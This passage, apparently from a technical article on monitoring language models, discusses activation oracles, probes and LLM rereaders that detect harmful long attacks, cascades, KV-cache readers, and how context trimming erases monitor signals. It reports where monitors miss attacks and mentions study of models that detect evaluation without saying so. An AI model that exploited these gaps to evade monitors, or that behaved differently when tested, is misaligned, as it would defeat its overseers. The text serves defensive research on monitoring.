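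An oracle may also report a judgment that it made itself. Given the state at the period after "Sydney", it might reconstruct the sentence about Australia and use its own knowledge of geography to call it false, even if the observed model never judged the claim. Researchers call this reconstruction *text inversion*. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested it by reconstructing the input text from hidden states and answering questions from the reconstruction alone. On some tasks, this did about as well as the methods that describe hidden states directly.

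The wording of a question can also influence an oracle. To test whether a model believes it is being evaluated, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders, because the oracle may favor the word that comes last. The paper then compares the two words' scores rather than relying on the written answer. Bauer and colleagues give a similar reason to use scores. On a yes-or-no task, one oracle tended to answer "No" every time and was right only half the time, but its scores separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.83.

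### Letting another model reread the text

The simplest alternative to reading hidden states is to ask a second language model whether the text is harmful. This needs no access to the first model's internals, and it can catch things that the first model failed to detect. But if the second model is about as large as the first, it can nearly double the compute needed for every reply. It can also miss a passage in a long text, just as the first can.

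The three Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues used this way missed more of the long attacks than the rolling-window probe did. The probe missed 3.03%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.06%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.42%, and the small Flash-Lite model 55.41%. However, the Gemini models raised fewer false alarms than the probe on long harmless text. In conversations where a harmful purpose became clear only over several turns, Flash missed 13.51% and the probe missed 26.25%. A short window seems to work well when the evidence is in one place, but rereading may work better when the evidence is spread out.

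A *cascade* combines the probe with a language model. The probe scores every prompt, accepts those below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to the language model. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. A cascade with Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. The differences in error are uncertain because the margins overlap.

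A cascade can't make up for bad pooling. In the invented example, the mean-pooled score of −1.9994 indicates with high confidence that the text is harmless, so the monitor would never send it to the second model. With a rolling window, the monitor could send the second model the highest-scoring passage and some of its surroundings instead of all 900,000 tokens, which should also make the passage harder to overlook.

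*KV-PRM* (2026) proposes a middle way between a small probe and a complete second reading. A model that checks reasoning processes a few new query tokens against the existing key-value cache instead of rereading the whole text. The paper argues that the best possible reader of the cache would make no more errors than the best possible reader of the text. It also argues that, under certain assumptions, the benefit of each extra query token shrinks so quickly that a single token gives the best balance of benefit and computation. But an argument about an ideal reader doesn't guarantee that a trained one will find a particular sentence among 900,000 tokens, as the early Gemini probes show.

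### When software summarizes or trims the context

All these methods require the relevant states to still exist when the monitor looks for them. In long-running AI agents, those states are often gone by then. The software around an agent controls what stays in its context. According to *Lachesis* (2026), it keeps some parts across turns and discards others while the session continues, for example when a sub-agent finishes its task. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) describes software that also replaces messages, after which the cache entries for the old messages are no longer useful.

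Suppose an agent's software replaces the travel guide with a summary. The model reads the summary as new text, so any falsehood signal at the original token 500 is gone. If the summary repeats that Sydney is the capital, the model can judge the claim again. If it mentions only the hotels, neither the model nor a monitor that reads its current states can detect the mistake. The original judgment is kept only if the summary includes it, such as in a note that the guide contains an error.

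If the software deletes the guide's cache entries but keeps those for later messages, the later entries still depend on what the model read in the guide, and they might carry a copy of a judgment whose evidence no longer exists. If the software instead rebuilds the context from the remaining text, the model recomputes every later entry and the copy disappears. The visible text is the same in both cases, but a monitor could get different scores.

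Removing part of the context can also change how the model judges the rest. If the software keeps the account of the volcanic eruption but drops the later note that it came from a novel, the model may go back to treating it as fact. If the software drops a system message that requires English, a later request for French no longer conflicts with anything in the context. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often summarizing or trimming changes a model's judgments in this way.

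A monitor can avoid some of these losses by scoring text as the model reads it and saving the scores, which take up little space. For a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, storing the states of one layer for 900,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes at two bytes per number, while storing one four-byte score per token takes less than 4 megabytes. A maximum or a rolling window needs even less, because the monitor can update it with each token. Kramár and colleagues show that the attention probe can also be updated this way, by keeping running totals for the numerator and denominator of its formula.

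Saved scores preserve what a probe could read at the time, but they don't reflect later text. The eruption would still be scored as a factual report after the note about the novel. The monitor would therefore also need to ask about the passage again while both it and the note are still in the context, because trimming may leave nothing to connect them.
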